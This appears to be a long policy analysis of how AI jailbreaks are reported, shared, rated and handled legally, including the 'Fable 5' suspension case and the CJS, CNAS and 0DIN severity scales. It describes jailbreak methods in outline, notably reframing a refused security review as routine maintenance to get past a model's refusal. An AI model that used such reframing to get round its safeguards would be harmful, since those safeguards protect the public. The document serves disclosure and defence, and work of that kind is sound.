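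With numbers this small, a few changed policies would shift the percentages a lot. Still, the order makes sense, because security teams are used to asking whether an attacker can harm the company or another customer. Someone who extracts a model takes the company's property, and someone who reads another user's data harms that user. A jailbreaker manipulates only their own conversation, and the people at risk are strangers who may never use the product.

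The label on a report can also affect whether a company accepts it. More companies accept reports of harmful output than reports of jailbreaks, so a company might reject a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions if it is reported as a jailbreak, but accept it if it is reported as harmful output.

The survey covers policies up to August 2025. Ten companies also ran private bounties, open only to invited researchers. Outsiders can't see what these bounties cover, and some may include jailbreaks.

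A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the routes open to someone with a jailbreak of a leading model. As of 3 August 2026 they were:

| Developer | Route | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Anthropic must accept the researcher, who signs a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no confidentiality agreement |
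| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | OpenAI must accept the researcher, who signs a confidentiality agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in its products | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address for model issues | Outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme, which excludes jailbreaks | – |

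The two weapons bounties have strict confidentiality terms. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without its consent, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If the researcher with the three-model jailbreak reports it to Anthropic's bounty, they may not be free to warn OpenAI and Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the legal position unclear, which is enough to deter a careful researcher from sharing the jailbreak with the other companies.

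Anthropic itself could still pass the jailbreak to OpenAI and Google, since both belong to the Forum. But Anthropic would decide whether to do so, and neither the researcher nor any other outsider could check whether it had.

Developers have a good reason for some confidentiality, because attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. In ordinary software, however, researchers traditionally agreed to an embargo of only a few months, during which they could still privately tell other affected companies. A permanent ban on disclosing even repaired flaws is much stricter than the danger requires, at least for a general description that leaves out the prompt.

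Anthropic's cyber programme is closer to the older practice, because researchers coordinate the timing of publication with the company and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the programme after the US government's intervention over Fable 5. Pressure very likely played a part, but a company could also have honest reasons to be more cautious about biological weapons, where a single leaked answer might do more damage than most leaked hacking tips.

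Outside these programmes, a report may go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. More than nine months later, Barton-Cooper had received only an automated reply. One case can't show how often this happens, and the company may have fixed the flaw without replying. But without a reply, a researcher can't tell whether it is safe to discuss the jailbreak.

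Personal contacts help a little. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper report that developers dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. Both would benefit from the changes they propose, and this is only their side of the story.

### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

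Google has given several reasons for keeping jailbreaks out of its vulnerability programme. Piao and colleagues quote two, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete mitigation may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a third, that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google therefore prefers to collect reports through its products.

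Other companies have excluded AI flaws on similar grounds. Meta objected that some flaws can't be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI objected that some can't be fixed directly.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a fix doesn't have to take long, since some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the reporting tools in Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. The alternative is a form for reporting unlawful content, with a notice that filling it in doesn't guarantee any action. In both cases the user reports a particular answer and has nowhere to describe the method that produced it.

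A developer that receives a jailbreak report containing only the model's answer can see that something went wrong, but it may have to search its logs to learn how. If the report also includes the method, the developer can test it on other models and with other questions straight away.

Google is right that a patch doesn't stop jailbreaks for good, because attackers can turn to another technique. This is a good argument against paying for every jailbreak as if it were an ordinary bug, but a weaker one against having an address where people can send the worst ones. A company can avoid getting many trivial reports by limiting its programme to universal jailbreaks on a few severe topics, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

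The "own session" argument fails for those severe topics because someone who obtains instructions for a nerve agent in their own chat can hurt many people outside it. The argument works much better for a user who gets a chatbot to swear.

### From a researcher to every affected party

The researcher could also report the three-model jailbreak to each company separately. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined what that involves by comparing 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers.

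The 12 systems' reporting forms had little in common. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way. Most of these systems handled security flaws or incidents in general, so their openness doesn't apply to the confidential jailbreak bounties.

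Longer forms were not always more useful. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. A user might reach Claude through its website, another company's coding tool or a direct connection for programmers, and the safeguards may differ. Yet most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, which makes a case urgent, but only two of the systems included that question.

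Finding the right form is harder than filling it in, which is a nuisance but probably not the main obstacle. By the survey's counts, the general forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have between 26 and 39 fields in total, and a determined researcher could complete them in an afternoon. But many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and even fewer knew of the security agencies. Researchers who do find the right form may then learn that jailbreaks are out of scope.

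Reporting a flaw to each vendor separately can also fail to get it fixed. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier research team that told several companies that an imperceptible change to a text's encoding could mislead their language models. The attack was not a jailbreak, but it also affected many vendors at once. The team got little response, and most of the model providers did not fix the flaw at the time.

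In software security, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handles reports of flaws that affect more than one company. It has operated at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute since 1988. A researcher reports a flaw to CERT/CC once, and its staff then contact the affected companies, help arrange repairs and set an embargo. They publish an advisory once fixes are out. Because no single company controls the finding, none can keep it secret permanently.

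CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's systems, including AI systems, and people can report anonymously. In 2025 it published a note on "systemic" jailbreaks, which affected several companies' products. AI researchers can therefore report jailbreaks to CERT/CC, although few seem to know this.

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to make this route easier to find and use. It works in four steps:

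1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. The tool then shows only the questions relevant to that case. Six fields are compulsory, and a thorough report can use up to 30.
3. It turns the answers into a standard file that other organisations' software can read. By default, it keeps no copy.
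4. The reporter can download the file or have the tool send it to developers, security agencies and databases of their choice, including CERT/CC.

If a report involves child sexual abuse material, the tool stops the normal process at the first step and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even as evidence. Few of the other systems gave any guidance on this, so a well-meaning tester of an image model could end up in serious legal trouble.

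FLARE-AI would let someone report the three-model jailbreak with one form instead of three. It can't make Google accept the report, nor can it release a bounty participant from a confidentiality agreement. Longpre and colleagues built the tool with advice from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. But it only came out in July 2026, and the researchers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

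Sending a report to more recipients also creates a risk, since each one is another place from which an unrepaired jailbreak could leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the sending function if recipients lack proper access controls. FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the reports, but this protects only against leaks from the tool itself.

Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. This seems to conflict with the Forum's account, which says its members exchange whole collections of jailbreaks. Both could be right, because the Forum's exchange is confidential and would leave little evidence for outsiders to find. Its members may also be sharing mostly jailbreaks they found themselves rather than ones reported to them.

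### From companies to the US government

Governments already see many jailbreaks through their own testing and through contests. The US government has also announced several permanent channels for sharing information about AI security, but it's doubtful whether any of them would handle the three-model jailbreak.

The newest channel is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with other agencies, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. AI tools now find large numbers of software flaws, and the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for them, confirm them and help distribute patches. It covers all kinds of software, not just AI systems, and the order does not use the word "jailbreak".

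The clearinghouse launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages it and the Software Engineering Institute helped develop the platform that receives reports. Because the institute also runs CERT/CC, adding jailbreaks later might not be technically difficult, but the order doesn't call for it.

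Even for software flaws, Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but not order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, which a company would want to know before handing over a working jailbreak. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first.

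A second channel, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), seems not to exist yet. ISACs are bodies through which companies, usually in one industry, exchange warnings about attacks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one on AI security threats. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described its development as an "ongoing policy dialogue". Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that he knew of no completion date.

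A private group has been using the name AI-ISAC, but it is separate from the centre of that name in the Action Plan. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a launch in October 2025, with former government officials among the speakers. The information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, makes its own proposal in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Using an existing centre would save time, but it would still need staff who can judge a jailbreak.

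The closest thing to a working federal channel is the playbook that CISA (2025) published in January 2025 for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It covers which legal protections apply and what the agency does with a report. A developer could presumably use it to report a serious jailbreak. However, CISA's incident form had 18 to 20 compulsory fields, more than any other form in the comparison by Longpre and colleagues.

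CISA's role in AI policy is also uncertain. Geller reported in November that the White House had left the agency out of its new AI task force (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). A company that wants to warn the government about a jailbreak therefore has to work out who is in charge.

### Legal obstacles

People also keep jailbreaks to themselves for legal reasons other than confidentiality agreements. A company may fear that a report will be used against it in court. If someone later causes harm with the jailbreak, the victims' lawyers could use the report as proof that the company knew of the danger and was slow to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this risk gives companies a reason not to acknowledge reports, and they cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that it could deter developers from documenting risks at all.

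They have no direct evidence that any company ignored a jailbreak to avoid liability, though developers clearly care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill, SB 3444, that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, but it withdrew its support after public criticism. Ignoring reports would be a risky way to avoid liability, because the sender keeps a copy and a court might treat a company that ignored a warning more harshly than one that tried to fix the problem.

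Researchers who look for jailbreaks face legal risks because they have to ask for harmful output, which breaks most developers' terms of use. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws but only 18% of the others. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not cover someone who looks for them.

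Competition law also complicates direct sharing between developers. Authorities are wary when rivals exchange confidential information about their products, because it can help them coordinate prices or plans. The Frontier Model Forum therefore designed its agreement to comply with antitrust rules. The narrow categories and the list of permitted uses probably help with this, since members would find it hard to collude through a jailbreak collection they may use only for safety. These restrictions also make it harder to extend the exchange informally to a researcher or a new company.

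Some of the legal protection for sharing security information in the US is also shrinking. The Department of Homeland Security recently set up a council called ANCHOR-CI, where companies that run critical infrastructure can discuss threats with the government. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protection that its predecessor gave participants so that executives could discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory trouble.

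A broader protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. A stopgap keeps this protection in place only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. A long renewal has stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

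It's unclear how much a lapse would matter for jailbreaks, because Congress wrote the law for attacks on computer systems, years before chatbots became common. The law might cover a jailbreak that makes an AI agent break into a network. But getting a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen isn't an attack on a computer system in the usual sense, so a cautious lawyer might not rely on the law there even while it is in force. A renewal that named AI jailbreaks would settle the question for companies, though not for researchers bound by bounty terms.

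### The proposal for a jailbreak clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want changes in two stages. For now, they ask developers to narrow their confidentiality terms. Researchers would still have to keep prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could tell governments and other affected developers, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Developers would also publish how they grade jailbreaks, accept reports year-round and routinely share data with each other. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the Forum's members to use its agreement heavily, and the public to know how much they use it.

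Later, an independent organisation would take over much of the work. It would differ from Gold Eagle in dealing with jailbreaks of AI models, and from FLARE-AI in having staff who judge the reports. The three-model jailbreak would pass through it like this:

1. The researcher submits it once, after an identity check.
2. Staff grade its severity on a common scale, with outside specialists to check whether the answers are really dangerous.
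3. They notify Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that leaves reasonable time for repairs.
4. When the embargo ends, the researcher gets public credit and a bounty from a fund that the developers pay into. The organisation publishes statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each model's developer took to fix them.

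With the clearinghouse, a researcher would not need to know whom to contact, or to choose between collecting a bounty and warning the other companies. A company could not quietly ignore the report, because the clearinghouse would have a record of it. The statistics would also include the repair times that the Forum has not published.

Developers might hesitate for the same reasons. A company afraid of lawsuits doesn't want a dated notice from an independent body on record, so the plan would probably need some legal protection for companies that respond promptly. Companies with the strongest safeguards gain least from pooling reports, but they might still join if customers or governments came to expect it. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it a far more attractive target for thieves than one company's files.

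CERT/CC shows that the general arrangement can last for decades, but software is an easier case because CERT/CC's staff can usually tell which products contain a faulty piece of code. With jailbreaks, someone would have to test the prompt on each company's models and decide which ones count as affected. A prompt that works 60% of the time on one model and 2% of the time on another reveals a serious flaw in the first, but is arguably still worth reporting to the company that makes the second.

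The length of the embargo would be hard to settle too. In the simple race model above, which uses invented numbers, increasing the time for sharing and repair from one month to three lowers the chance that five pooling developers beat a lone attacker from 75% to 62%. Against five attackers who also pool, the chance falls from 30% to 11%. Embargoes of a few months, as used for software, may therefore be too long for jailbreaks, particularly as a developer can often add a filter much faster than it can retrain a model.

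The plan works least well for open-weight models. Nobody can patch the downloaded copies, so an embargo that lasts until every affected model is safe would never end. The clearinghouse would need a rule for such cases from the start. For example, it could publish a general description of the jailbreak after a fixed date but withhold the prompt.

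## Rating a reported jailbreak: the Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic judged the severity of one reported jailbreak so differently that Anthropic's newest models went offline for nearly three weeks. There was no agreed way to rate jailbreaks at the time. Anthropic and several partners have since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, and the June case is a good test of it.

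### From release to suspension

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

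Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials and shared a report on the method. At least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning.

Early on Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but didn't explain what it was. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad. CNAS calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

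The controls barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

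### How serious was it?

The government treated the jailbreak as a threat to national security and described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. This suggests officials worried more about what else a jailbreak of this model might release than about what Amazon's researchers had obtained. A source familiar with the government's thinking also blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem as isolated when the company could have fixed it or paused access.

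Anthropic called the reported jailbreak "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". After reviewing the report, Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight models Anthropic names could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was the mild kind, which unlocks only requests that are probably harmless.

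The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code that they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

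Moussouris doesn't consider this a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws in the same way every day. But Fable 5 had refused the direct request, so the researchers got help that its safeguards were blocking. That is a jailbreak by the usual definition, though possibly a trivial one.

Her test scripts and Anthropic's exploit code may well be the same thing, since one way to check a repair is to try the attack it should stop. In a list of permitted and blocked uses published after the suspension, Anthropic rated fixing known flaws as benign, finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk. Fable 5 is supposed to refuse to develop exploits. By those ratings, most of the reported results were mild, but at least one looks like something the filter should have stopped.

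The public evidence favours Anthropic, but Anthropic ran the comparison and chose Moussouris as the reviewer. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the company was not paying her, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. As far as she knew, she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the controls. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report, so their support shows how much defenders value the model but not how dangerous the jailbreak was.

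Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department too. If its view of the old safeguards was available on 12 June, it doesn't seem to have changed the decision.

The comparison with weaker models covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, some of which were already public. A weaker model's success on those flaws can't show whether the same technique would have let Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Testing that would require trying the technique on much harder code. Officials had some reason to worry about that possibility, but they imposed the controls about a day after Amazon's call, which left little time for anyone to check.

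Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the fix, since the new classifier blocks the technique almost every time, but right about the effect on defenders, who now have more of their requests refused.

### Sharing first and rating later

Within hours, Amazon's report reached people who had the power to act, which most current reporting channels can't guarantee. But the recipients had no common method for judging what it meant. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for such cases. They would reproduce the jailbreak and variants of it, test them on models from across the industry, rate the severity, and only then choose a response. In June, the government responded before the comparison with other models took place.

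Other jailbreaks had drawn no such response. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and on breadth alone that jailbreak is worse than anything in Amazon's report. The government's view that only Mythos-level models are dangerous enough would explain the difference, but not why officials let Fable 5 be released even though UK AISI had jailbroken it too. As CNAS notes, Anthropic reported in the model card that the institute developed a jailbreak for single messages within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Perhaps Anthropic had blocked that jailbreak before release, or perhaps the officials who took Amazon's call didn't know about it.

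Without a severity rating, people are more likely to judge a jailbreak report by their own fears and interests. A developer has every reason to call the jailbreak narrow, and an official who might be blamed for an attack has every reason to assume the worst. If a phone call can take a model offline within a day, a company might also be tempted to make one about a rival's model. Amazon is unlikely to want to sabotage Anthropic, given its stake in the company, although it also makes its own models. An honest researcher might hesitate to report a minor jailbreak if doing so could take the model offline.

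An agreed scale might not have prevented the suspension, since the two sides also distrusted each other. But with one, Amazon would have known what a report needs to contain, starting with how other models respond to the same requests.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Anthropic outlined the scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days. It is working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The model is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

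| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The model gives expert-level help that could do severe harm |
| Breadth | How many distinct attack tasks it works for | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
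| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain depends on whether the answers would help a cybersecurity expert or only a novice, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that produces many wrong answers among the right ones gets a lower capability score, because the attacker still needs cybersecurity expertise to tell them apart.

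The rating then takes three steps:

1. The rater scores capability gain. If it is zero, the rating stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, "informational".
2. Otherwise, the rater scores the other axes and adds up all four. The total gives a provisional level: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). A low enough total can also mean CJS-0.
3. The rater may raise the provisional level but may not lower it.

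The draft gives three main reasons for raising a jailbreak's level. The jailbreak may have produced a single output that is alarming by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may become much worse when an attacker combines it with other known jailbreaks.

For example, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack that common tutorials already teach is rated CJS-0.

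Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores fits this if every extra point on an axis multiplies the danger by about the same factor *b*. For scores *g*, *r*, *e* and *d* on the four axes, the danger is then

*b*^*g* × *b*^*r* × *b*^*e* × *b*^*d* = *b*^(*g* + *r* + *e* + *d*)

On this reading, a capability gain of zero would multiply the danger by 1 and leave the rest of the score unchanged, so the scale needs a separate rule to stop when the gain is zero.

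Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. Suppose, for illustration, that every axis ran from 0 to 4 with equal weight. A famous, easy jailbreak that offers slightly more than existing tools might score 1, 1, 4 and 4. A less convenient one that gives expert-level help might score 4, 2, 2 and 2. Both add up to 10, but most security teams would surely fix the second one first. They could raise the second jailbreak's level but not lower the first's.

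The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing result, but the developer can still do so by choosing low scores on the axes.

### When the same behaviour gets a lower rating

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component used by very many Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker could have broken into systems that nobody knew were vulnerable.

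If someone jailbreaks a current model and gets exactly the same answer, the capability gain is zero because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The rating stops there, and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

The example also shows why raters need to be able to raise a level. If the 2021 jailbreak had worked only for Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth and its total might have been modest. Raters could still have raised its level, because the draft lists a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output severe enough to justify a higher one.

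By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be CJS-0 or CJS-1. It was easy to use, but if weaker models can do everything in the report, the capability gain is at or near zero. The scale therefore supports the argument that Anthropic, its main author, made during the dispute. The argument can still be right, because it makes sense to measure what an attacker gains over existing tools. With that measure, the two sides in June could also have tested whether GPT-5.5 could do everything in the report.

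"Existing tools" include other companies' models, some of which are easy to jailbreak, as FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If a rater counts what those models do after a jailbreak as widely available, a weakly defended model lowers the rating of jailbreaks on every other model of similar ability. Each developer could then truthfully rate its own jailbreak as harmless because attackers could use another model, and no developer would have to fix anything. Raters could avoid this by giving two scores for capability gain, one that counts other jailbroken models as existing tools and one that doesn't.

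A rating also needs a date, because the factors behind it change. A jailbreak's capability gain falls as other tools improve, and its discoverability jumps if someone leaks the technique. Pooling jailbreak prompts could itself raise a rating, since it risks a leak.

### How CNAS and 0DIN rate jailbreaks

Two other schemes measure some of the same things. On 26 June, before Anthropic had published its draft, CNAS proposed its own four axes for government use. The bug bounty company 0DIN uses a formula that it describes in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*.

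| What matters | CJS | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of harmful requests it works for | Breadth | Universality | Retargetability |
| Danger or quality of the output | Capability gain | Unlocks | Fidelity |
| How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion | – |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | – | – |
| Whether it lasts through long conversations and agent tasks | – | Depth | – |
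| How many companies' models it breaks | – | – | Blast radius |

The most useful thing CNAS adds is depth, or how long a jailbreak keeps working. A jailbreak that works for only one message can leak a paragraph of advice, but one that lasts through a long agent task could let the model carry out much of an attack itself. The CJS scale might reflect this indirectly, through capability gain or ease of weaponization, but a rater could easily miss it. CNAS also covers all kinds of harm, but it gives no numbers, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree on whether the jailbreak is an emergency.

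0DIN's formula is much more precise:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*R* + 0.3*F*)

*V* is the share of tested companies with models the jailbreak breaks, and *M* is the share of tested models it breaks. *R* is the share of tested subjects it works for, and *F* is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak breaks seven of ten models, from three of five companies, and works for two of three subjects with 80% quality, which gives it a score of 6.95 out of 10.

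Anyone with the same test results would get the same score, which makes the formula convenient for ranking bounty submissions. But 70% of the weight goes to various kinds of breadth. A jailbreak scores only 3.5 if it breaks one model out of 31, from one of five companies, and gives perfect instructions for a single terrible weapon. A jailbreak that works on every model and subject but gives answers of 50% quality scores 8.5.

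The formula also doesn't account for how dangerous each subject is. One of 0DIN's five standard tests checks whether the model will reproduce a passage of *Harry Potter*, and it counts as much as a test about a chemical or biological weapon. The score would be close to useless for deciding whether to suspend a model.

0DIN also ignores what other tools can do, so Log4Shell would score the same today as in 2021 if the models gave the same answers. This makes scores more stable, but they don't distinguish new dangers from old ones. The company does exclude from its bounties jailbreaks that work only on models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere, because it finds these models too willing to break their own rules. Under the CJS scale, a weak model could make a jailbreak of a rival's model look less serious.

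### Who decides, and for which harms

The CJS draft doesn't settle who decides the rating when a developer, a researcher and a government disagree. Developers mostly rate jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules that outsiders can't see, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers have a reason to give low ratings. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, so a severe rating is bad publicity.

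Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrode the expert, its leadership would have to sign off and the decision would appear in published statistics. A company could still override the expert repeatedly, but readers could see a pattern of low grades in the statistics.

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, favours moving the scale to an outside body and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits to the bias. The project's founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers'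 influence without removing it.

Experience with CVSS suggests that even a neutral scale can mislead. Resilient Cyber cites research showing that organisations that fix flaws by CVSS severity alone do no better than if they picked them at random. A CVSS base score leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. CISA has since dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines in favour of a method that considers such factors.

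The CJS scale has the same gap. None of its four axes records where the model is running, even though a jailbreak that makes a customer service chatbot rude could be disastrous in an agent that controls a company's servers. The axes also don't record whether criminals are already using the jailbreak. Yet Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and its example is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Active use matters to Anthropic's response, so it should probably be part of the rating.

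The scale also covers only cybersecurity. An attacker with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory skill, so a score for ease of weaponization that mostly reflects prompting would leave out the hardest part. The baseline is also harder to test for biological weapons. Anthropic could run weaker models on the same code to see whether they found the same flaws, but nobody can safely check a pathogen recipe by following it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to agree on scales for other catastrophic risks too, which would need different tests as well as new examples.

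### The scale and the reporting programme since June

Anthropic's idea of a common scale has spread to the wider industry. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the CJS axes. The four companies named as working on the CJS draft all belong to the Forum, so the proposal is probably a successor to that draft. Support from the Forum's other members, such as OpenAI, would make ratings comparable across more models. But the Forum represents the companies whose models it would rate, so an independent arbiter is still needed.

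Anthropic has also promised to tell the government quickly about "significant" jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards for independent testing. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant unless the two sides agree on a scale and set a threshold, such as CJS-3 or above. Anthropic reported no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, but "critical" is the name of the top CJS level, so if Anthropic was using the draft scale, there could still have been a CJS-3 jailbreak.

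When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it launched an unpaid programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model. It's hard to tell what the programme has achieved. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the programme would have to cover them too to remain useful.

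## Who should see a working jailbreak prompt

A jailbreak becomes more dangerous as more attackers have it, which is why the CJS scale counts discoverability. But developers can't test their models against a prompt they have never seen. Someone who finds a jailbreak therefore has to choose how widely to share it, from telling a single company to posting the full prompt online.

### Five levels of access

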